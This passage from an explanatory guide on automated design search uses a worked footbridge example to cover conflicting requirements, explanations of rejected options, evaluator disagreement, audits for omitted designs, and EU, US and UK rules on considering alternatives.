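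There can be several conflicts at once. Suppose the closure limit is 7 days instead of 60. Only D meets it, and D costs 3.1 million euros, so the budget now conflicts with closure as well as with carbon. One pass of the deletion method finds only one of these conflicts, and the order of testing determines which. If the program tries removing the budget, then carbon, then closure, it finds the conflict between budget and closure, but if it tries closure before carbon, it finds the one between budget and carbon.

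A council that saw only the second conflict might raise the carbon cap to 620 tonnes and still have no valid bridge. As *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains, a solution exists only after removing at least one requirement from every conflict set. The budget is in both conflict sets, and raising it to 3.1 million euros lets D meet all three requirements. The team should therefore rerun the check after each proposed change.

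Some solvers can find conflict sets automatically. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a tool for this, but notes that a problem may have many conflict sets and that such tools generally don't guarantee finding the one with the fewest requirements. An evolutionary search can't prove a conflict, so a team using one should report that no bridge it evaluated met both limits, not that the combination is impossible.

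A penalty score would settle the same conflict without showing it to anyone. Suppose the program minimises:

score = euros over budget + penalty rate × tonnes over the cap

With the original three limits, C scores 500,000 and B scores 20 times the penalty rate. The program returns only B if the rate is below 25,000 euros per tonne and only C if it is above, so whoever set the rate has chosen between a looser cap and a bigger budget, probably without realising it.

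Penalties can be more transparent than this. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* describes repairing an unsolvable problem by adding an allowance to each requirement and penalising its use. If the report includes the allowances, such as "20 tonnes over the cap", readers can at least see which requirement was relaxed. They should also see the alternative, in this case spending another 500,000 euros.

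### Answering "why not this one?"

Conflict sets can also explain why the program didn't recommend a particular design. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) turn the user's question about that design into an extra requirement. They add a second requirement, that the score be at least as good as the recommended design's, and look for a conflict. If the program recommends bridge B, with equal weights and no carbon cap, the answer can take three forms.

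| Question | Conflict | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why not a concrete truss? | With the rule against concrete trusses | It breaks a requirement |
| Why not D? | With the requirement on the score | It is valid but scores worse |
| Why not the concrete bridge with B's cost and carbon? | None | It is as good as B |

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out how much worse an alternative scores because they consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. A design report should include this difference so that readers can decide whether it matters. Here, they need to know both that D is 0.158 behind B and that the score doesn't include river closure.

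The third kind of answer is easy to get wrong. In an example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, a student asks why a degree plan doesn't put a programming course in semester 3. Moving it there would have been equally good, but a language model working without the conflict check gave the false explanation that the move would break the prerequisites of other courses. They attribute this error to models accepting what a question assumes. A team that uses a language model to write explanations should therefore run the conflict check first and give the model the result.

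The format of that result also matters. When GPT-4o received a plain list of the conflicting requirements, its explanations covered 64% of the relevant reasons in the degree-planning test and 69% in a project-scheduling test. When the list also showed how the requirements were connected, coverage rose to 84% and 85%, respectively. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may need less help. Lera-Leri and colleagues judged the explanations by counting reasons and applying a readability formula, so we don't know whether people would find the fuller ones more useful.

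### When evaluators disagree

People or programs may also judge the same quality differently. *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design* (Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues, 2026) presents Muse, a tool that fits a separate surrogate model to each source of ratings. Muse measures disagreement about a design as the variance of the surrogates' predictions, weighting every source equally.

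Suppose an architect, a panel of residents and a computer model of visual appeal each rate the look of two bridges from 0 to 1, and the surrogate models predict these ratings.

| Bridge | Architect | Residents | Computer model | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.127 |

The bridges look equally attractive from their averages alone. The disagreement score shows that they aren't equally disputed, but it doesn't show who dislikes D, so the report should also print each source's rating.

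Disagreement can also come from a lack of data. Muse therefore compares the disagreement score with the surrogates' average predictive variance. If each prediction for D had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average variance would be 0.04, well below the disagreement score of 0.127, so the sources probably do disagree. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the average would be 0.16, so the team should collect more ratings before reporting a dispute.

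When a designer only picks favourites, the choices show which designs the designer prefers but not how good any of them is. Muse rescales the resulting scores to run from 0 to 1, so a designer's 0.9 and a simulator's 0.9 may mean different things, and part of the measured disagreement may come from the rescaling.

Muse shows disagreement between sources but doesn't search for designs that cause it. Its search maximises a weighted sum of the sources' predictions, so it may spend little time on designs that one source scores high and another scores low. Fernandes Junior and colleagues defend the weighted sum because designers can see how much each source contributes. But a team that wants to find disputed designs should also run a separate search on each source's predictions and report the best result from each.

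Their demonstration suggests why this might help. They redesigned an on–off switch using different combinations of a student designer, a language model and a formula for visual appeal. Only the run guided by the student alone produced every feature the student wanted. Each combination was run only once, so this is weak evidence.

In computer tests where the sources rated designs at different speeds, separate surrogates were more accurate than a single one in 54% to 72% of runs. The separate surrogates had an advantage in this comparison because the single one could use only the designs that the slowest source had rated. When every source rated the same designs, both approaches gave identical results.

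The evidence from users is weaker. Fifteen designers each made two charts with Muse, one guided only by their own preferences and the other also guided by a simulator that predicts where readers will look. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the two. In interviews, most preferred having the simulator, usually because it gave them confidence, but many didn't understand what it measured. The study did not formally test whether designers used the disagreement scores or changed the weights in response. Muse offers a practical way to calculate disagreement, but nobody has shown that seeing it leads to better decisions.

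### A one-page report on the footbridges

This invented report uses the council's original three limits. The ranges are one standard deviation either way.

| Bridge | Cost (million euros) | Carbon (tonnes) | River closure (days) | Main reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steel truss | 2.0 ± 0.10 | 800 ± 40 | 42 ± 7 | Lowest cost |
| B, steel beam | 2.3 ± 0.12 | 620 ± 31 | 42 ± 7 | Lowest carbon within the budget |
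| C, timber arch built on site | 3.0 ± 0.15 | 560 ± 28 | 42 ± 7 | Cheapest under the carbon cap |
| D, prefabricated timber | 3.1 ± 0.16 | 570 ± 29 | 2 ± 1 | Shortest river closure |
| E, reclaimed steel | 4.0 ± 0.20 | 200 ± 10 | 42 ± 7 | Lowest carbon |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Build B, if the council accepts 620 tonnes of carbon instead of 600. |
| Unresolved conflict | No evaluated bridge meets both the 2.5 million euro budget and the 600-tonne cap. The council can raise the cap to 620 tonnes for B or the budget to 3.0 million euros for C. The 60-day closure limit plays no part. |
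| Who can change the limits | The finance committee set the budget. The climate committee set the cap, which is not a legal limit. |
| Exchange rates | A tonne of carbon saved costs about 1,670 euros from A to B, 11,670 from B to C and 2,780 from C to E. The rate from B to C is very uncertain. From C to D, each day of closure avoided costs 2,500 euros, and D adds 10 tonnes of carbon. |
| Judgement behind the recommendation | A tonne of carbon saved is worth 3,000 euros, and a day of open river is worth less than 16,250 euros. |
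| Reasons to choose another bridge | A, if a tonne saved is worth less than 1,670 euros. C, if the cap can't move and the council wants the cheapest bridge that meets it. D, if a day of open river is worth more than 16,250 euros. E, if a tonne saved is worth more than 4,050 euros. |
| Appearance | All three sources gave B 0.6. For D, the architect gave 0.9, the residents 0.8 and the computer model 0.1. Nobody has rated A, C or E. |
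| Not modelled | Upkeep after opening, noise during construction and the effect on local businesses. |
| Designs left out | A concrete bridge has the same cost and carbon as B, and the council can ask for its details. Another bridge costs 3.5 million euros and emits 2,000 tonnes, so A, B, C and D are all cheaper and cleaner. The team ruled out concrete trusses before the search. Nobody has evaluated a prefabricated steel bridge, which might combine a low cost with a short closure. |

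## Checking whether options were hidden

A one-page report can only list the omissions its writers know about. Someone outside the team, such as an engineer hired by the council, should therefore test whether the search or the report left out bridges worth seeing. Such omissions are usually accidental, so the reviewer doesn't have to suspect bad faith. The stored data is a sensible place to start, because checking it needs few new simulations.

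### Compare the report with the archive

The reviewer first checks that the archive is complete. A run with 100 designs per generation for 50 generations should leave about 5,000 records. If the file has only 4,200, the reviewer should find out why 800 are missing. The program may have skipped duplicates, which is harmless. But if the simulation crashed on those designs, and it crashes mostly on unusual shapes, the search may have excluded a whole type of bridge without evaluating any examples.

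The next step is to re-simulate a random sample of the stored designs and compare the results with the file. If 5% of the records are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong record, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The reviewer should also sample the invalid designs, taking some of each kind. A mistake in the check on timber joints could mark every timber bridge as invalid, and if the search produced few timber bridges, a simple random sample would probably contain none.

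The reviewer then rebuilds the trade-off front from the raw values and, for each recorded quality, compares the best value in the report with the best in the archive. If the report shows only bridges A, B, C and E, its shortest river closure is 42 days, but the archive also contains D, which closes the river for 2 days. The team may have a good reason for leaving out D, such as a site that no crane can reach, but they should be able to give it.

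Comparing the archive with the report finds designs that the team stored but left out of the report. If the search never evaluated a design, it will be missing from both, so the comparison won't detect the omission.

### Change the settings

The reviewer should change one setting at a time, because the settings affect the result for different reasons.

| Setting changed | Likely meaning if different kinds of bridge appear |
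|---|---|
| Weights | The result depends on a preference, so someone with authority should choose |
| Rescaling | The result depends on how the programmer handled the units |
| Random seed | The search is too short or unreliable |
| Optimiser | The method favours some kinds of bridge over others |

The reviewer can try new weights and rescaling rules on the stored designs in seconds. But if a weighted score guided the search, most of those designs will be near the old winner, so the reviewer should also run at least one new search with very different weights. For the last row, another version of the same algorithm is also worth trying, since Ambrosini found large differences between versions.

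Two runs can also give a rough estimate of how many kinds of bridge are still missing. Suppose the first run finds 12 kinds of valid bridge and the second finds 10, of which 8 also appeared in the first. The second run therefore found two-thirds of the kinds that the first had found. If it found two-thirds of all the kinds that exist, the total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The two runs found 14 different kinds between them, so about one is missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. For designs the estimate is usually too low, because a kind that is easy for one run to find tends to be easy for the other, and neither run can find a kind that the design variables can't describe.

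A stable result also doesn't rule out a missing objective. B could win with every seed and every optimiser, but if none of the runs include river closure, we can't use their agreement to judge D.

### Plant known good designs

A reviewer can take a design that engineers already know is sound and follow it through the process. Suppose another town has built a bridge like D.

| Stage | Check | Result for D |
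|---|---|---|
| Description | The design variables can describe it | Passes if construction method is a variable |
| Evaluation | The program calls it valid and gets its cost and carbon about right | Passes |
| Search | It survives to the end of the run | Probably fails, because C dominates it |
| Filtering | It stays when the program keeps only the front | Fails |
| Shortlist | It reaches the council | Depends on the shortlisting method |

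When the design fails at one stage, the reviewer should put it back by hand and test the next stage. Otherwise the team might fix the search without realising that the filter will delete the design anyway.

Comparing searches with and without the planted design can also show why D is missing. If D survives when planted but never appears otherwise, the search can keep such a bridge but can't find one, so it needs more evaluations or better starting designs. If D disappears even when planted, a rule is deleting it and a longer search won't help.

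The reviewer should plant a bad design as well, such as the useless 2,000-tonne bridge. If that bridge reaches the shortlist too, D's survival means little, because the process may be keeping almost everything. The team shouldn't know which designs are planted, or it may adjust the settings to suit them.

Losing a sound design is strong evidence of a problem, but keeping a few is weak evidence that there isn't one. If the process loses one good design in five, there is a 33% chance that five good planted designs will all survive. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 planted designs. People can only plant the kinds of bridge they already know about, and the process may treat unfamiliar kinds worse.

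### Push features to their limits

A reviewer can audit a report using the minimum-maximum search from energy planning. The reviewer runs the search on a feature, within the agreed slack, and compares the result with the range in the report. If the report includes only A, B, C and E, every option in it closes the river for 42 days. Minimising closure within 5% of the front finds D, which shows that a low-carbon bridge need not close the river for six weeks.

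The best features to test are those that residents have named and those the report makes claims about. Testing claims this way is the second of the five levels that Lombardi and colleagues set out. Some features are worth testing in only one direction. Maximising river closure, for example, would only find a bridge whose contractor works slowly.

This test can miss bridges between the extremes, such as one with a fairly short closure and fairly cheap upkeep. An evolutionary search also can't prove that no shorter closure exists, although for convex models ORACLE can put a limit on what remains unexplored.

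### Withhold one objective

The tests so far work best when the reviewer knows which qualities to look for. To see how the process might treat a concern that nobody has thought of, the team can remove a known objective, repeat the search and selection, and then calculate that objective for the reported designs.

Suppose the team withholds river closure and works with cost and carbon alone.

| Reported set | Bridges | Shortest closure (days) |
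|---|---|---|
| Winners under any weighted sum | A, B, E | 42 |
| Trade-off front | A, B, C, E | 42 |
| Front plus designs within 3% | A, B, C, E | 42 |
| Front plus designs within 5% | A, B, C, D, E | 2 |

The first three sets miss D, which needs 3.3% slack. The team should set the slack before the test, because afterwards it would be easy to choose a figure just large enough to include D.

The results also need comparing with chance. Three bridges picked at random from the five would include D 60% of the time, and four would include it 80% of the time. On average, random picks would have done better than the weighted sums or the front, because a search for low cost and carbon works against prefabrication. For a real archive, the reviewer can compare the shortlist with many random sets of valid designs of the same size. If only 1% of the valid designs have a short closure, a random set of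 20 has an 18% chance of including one, so a shortlist without one is not unusually poor.

One pass isn't enough, as the other two objectives show. The table gives the best value of the withheld objective in each set.

| Objective withheld | Front on the other two | Best on that front | Best with 5% slack | Best when each kind has its own front | Best of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River closure (days) | A, B, C, E | 42 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
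| Carbon (tonnes) | A, D | 570 | 570 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost (million euros) | D, E | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Slack helped only with river closure, because D is nearly as good as C on cost and carbon. E has by far the lowest carbon, but it costs twice as much as A and closes the river for just as long, so a team that had forgotten carbon would need 100% slack to keep E. Keeping a front for each combination of material and construction method did much better. But that set has an advantage, because it contains at least four of the five bridges, and someone who already knew about river closure chose construction method as a feature.

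Once the team has fixed its method, the reviewer should choose which objective to withhold. The team must then remove that objective from every stage, including any distances used to make the shortlist. Filtering the old archive again is quicker, but it tests only the reporting. Testing the search requires a new run, since the old archive may contain D only because the original search was minimising river closure.

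Passing every check is still indirect evidence, because the town might really have forgotten the bridge's appearance or upkeep, and these may relate to cost and carbon quite differently than river closure does.

### Measures of coverage and diversity

Coverage measures how much of the range of possible designs a set represents, and diversity measures how much the designs in the set differ from each other. A useless set can score well on either, so neither score alone proves that a team has shown enough variety, although teams sometimes offer one as proof.

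| Measure | Calculation | How a poor set can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest minus lowest value of a feature | One absurd design at each end |
| Filled cells | Share of cells that contain a design | Invalid or hopelessly expensive designs in the empty cells |
| Average distance | Mean distance over all pairs of designs | Two clusters of near-copies |
| Closest pair | Smallest distance between any two designs | A few bizarre designs, far apart |
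| Largest gap | Furthest that any archived design is from its nearest reported design | An archive from which someone has deleted the awkward designs |

The average distance between designs is particularly easy to misread. For example, six designs might differ in one feature that runs from 0 to 1. If three are at 0 and three are at 1, the average distance is 0.60. If all six are evenly spaced, it is only 0.47, even though people then have six different options instead of two.

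The largest gap is more useful for finding hidden options, because it compares the designs in the report with those the team could have shown. With cost, carbon and river closure each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a report containing A, B, C and E has a largest gap of 1.00, which is the distance from the omitted design D to C, the nearest design in the report. Replacing C with D reduces the gap to 0.36. But the measure covers only designs in the archive, so it misses the prefabricated steel bridge, which nobody has evaluated.

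Trivial variants can inflate any measure that rewards the number of different designs, since moving one bolt creates a new design. Invalid designs can also be counted if the model lacks a constraint. For example, a program might fill the cell for short closures with a prefabricated bridge whose sections are too long for any lorry to carry. The reviewer should count only designs that have passed the full simulation and an engineer's check, and that fall within the agreed slack. Two designs should count as different only if they differ in a feature someone has named, and by more than the model's error.

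### EU rules on alternatives

Some public bodies have a legal or official duty to consider alternatives. An automated search can make this difficult because the program may discard thousands of designs before the formal assessment begins.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/42/EC* (2001) covers public plans and programmes likely to have significant environmental effects, such as a regional energy or transport plan. Before adopting a plan, the authority must identify, describe and evaluate "reasonable alternatives", taking into account the plan's objectives and geographical scope. Environmental authorities and the public can comment on the draft and the assessment. When the authority adopts the plan, it must explain why it chose that plan in light of the other alternatives. Member States must ensure that the assessments are of sufficient quality.

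This duty isn't limited to alternatives that somebody has already studied, so it could in principle apply to a plan that an energy model discarded. But the directive's definitions don't specify what makes an alternative reasonable, and an authority is unlikely to assess discarded plans it never sees.

A separate, more narrowly worded directive covers individual projects. *Article 5* makes the developer responsible for the report. *Annex IV* (2020) requires a description of the reasonable alternatives "studied by the developer", for example in design, technology, location or size, along with the main reasons for the developer's choice and a comparison of the environmental effects.

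The authority that decides whether to approve the project examines the report, and people can challenge the approval in court. The EU's Court of Justice considered one such challenge, known as Holohan, in its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 7 November 2018*. Kilkenny County Council in Ireland wanted to extend a ring road across a protected river. It had rejected a bridge spanning the floodplain "at an early stage", in favour of a more cost-effective design. The planning board's inspector asked for more information on the rejected option, but the board approved the road anyway.

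According to *The Holohan Judgement*, a summary by IEMA, a professional body for environmental assessment, the court ruled that developers must report the environmental impact of all the main alternatives they studied, even those they rejected early. The case concerned an older version of the directive, which referred to "main alternatives" but, according to the Environmental Law Reports (2019), did not define the term.

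Holohan helps if an engineer looked at D and turned it down. But the council in Holohan knew about the option it had rejected, so the case doesn't settle what happens if a program evaluated D and deleted it before anyone looked. A developer could then argue that nobody had studied D. The wording may also discourage good records, since a developer with a full archive has more alternatives to explain.

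### US environmental review since 2025

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to federal agencies, so it would affect a town's footbridge only if the project involved a federal decision, such as a grant. The Act (42 U.S.C. § 4332) requires a detailed statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must include "a reasonable range of alternatives". Since Congress amended the Act in 2023, these must be technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. Agencies must also study alternatives wherever a proposal involves unresolved conflicts over how to use available resources, which might apply to a river that both boats and builders need.

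The Act still contains these duties, but the detailed rules for carrying them out have changed. From 1978, agencies followed regulations written by the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president. The council withdrew them in February 2025 and confirmed this in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). According to Pillsbury, a law firm, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. Two agencies could therefore treat the same discarded design differently.

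Other federal agencies with relevant expertise comment on the statement, and the public can read their comments. Courts also review the statement. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that courts often considered claims that an agency had looked at too narrow a range of alternatives. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions in these reviews, so such claims are probably harder to win now.

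The Act's wording doesn't limit the range to designs that the agency has already studied, so the range could include D. But the agency describes the purpose and need, and if it defines the need as a bridge within a fixed budget, D may not qualify. The range also doesn't have to include every feasible design, and people who have never heard of D can't object to its omission.

### The UK Treasury's Green Book

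HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) sets out how UK government departments and their agencies must assess proposals for significant public spending. They should begin with a long list of wide-ranging options, record why each one does or doesn't go further, and then study about five in detail, including carrying on with current arrangements. The Treasury acknowledges that people often overlook the long list and go straight to detailed analysis.

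The Treasury also advises against simple "weighting and scoring", because it lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency. It asks instead for "switching values", the values at which an assumption would change the decision. One example is the 16,250 euros per day at which D overtakes B.

A benefit-cost ratio divides a proposal's benefits by its costs, both measured in money. In its *Green Book Review 2025*, the Treasury promised to make clear that it does not endorse arbitrary thresholds for this ratio. The later *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* describes the problem as continued over-emphasis on these ratios in decisions. Under the 2026 guidance, departments should not reject a proposal just because its ratio is below a set value. Even a ratio below one may be acceptable if the proposal has large benefits that can't be expressed in money.

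The guidance also warns that the ratio can depend on whether a harm is subtracted from the benefits or added to the costs. Suppose a bridge has benefits of £6 million, costs £2 million to build and causes £2 million of climate damage. Subtracting the damage from the benefits gives a ratio of 4 ÷ 2 = 2.0, while adding it to the costs gives 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The net benefit is £2 million either way, but the bridge meets a threshold of 2 only with the first method.

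The people who review and approve a proposal are supposed to check that the long list was thorough. Civil Service World reports in *‘Radically’ shorter Green Book will support place-based budgeting and transformational change* that an independent advisory board will scrutinise how the Green Book review's actions are carried out, which is different from checking each proposal.

The Green Book comes closest to requiring a record of discarded options, but a department could still comply by shortlisting very similar designs. The usual shortlist consists of current arrangements, a minimum option, a preferred option, and more and less ambitious versions of the preferred option. All but the current arrangements could be steel beam bridges of different widths. The Green Book allows options with a different design but doesn't require them.

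The Treasury's recommended way of making the long list can also lose combinations. Teams consider one category of choice at a time, given the best choices so far, and discard any choice that fails. Suppose a team picks new steel as the best material and then considers construction methods. If the local crane can lift timber sections but not steel ones, the team might reject prefabrication. It would then never put together D, even though it had kept timber as a possible material.

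The Green Book's duty to record reasons applies to options that people put on the long list. If a team runs an optimiser first and starts the list with the winning design, the discarded designs may never count as options. The town can avoid this by treating the search as part of making the long list, and by having the contract cover the archive, the settings and time for a reviewer to rerun the search. It must do this before the search begins, because the program can't supply a record of D later if it deleted D without saving it.
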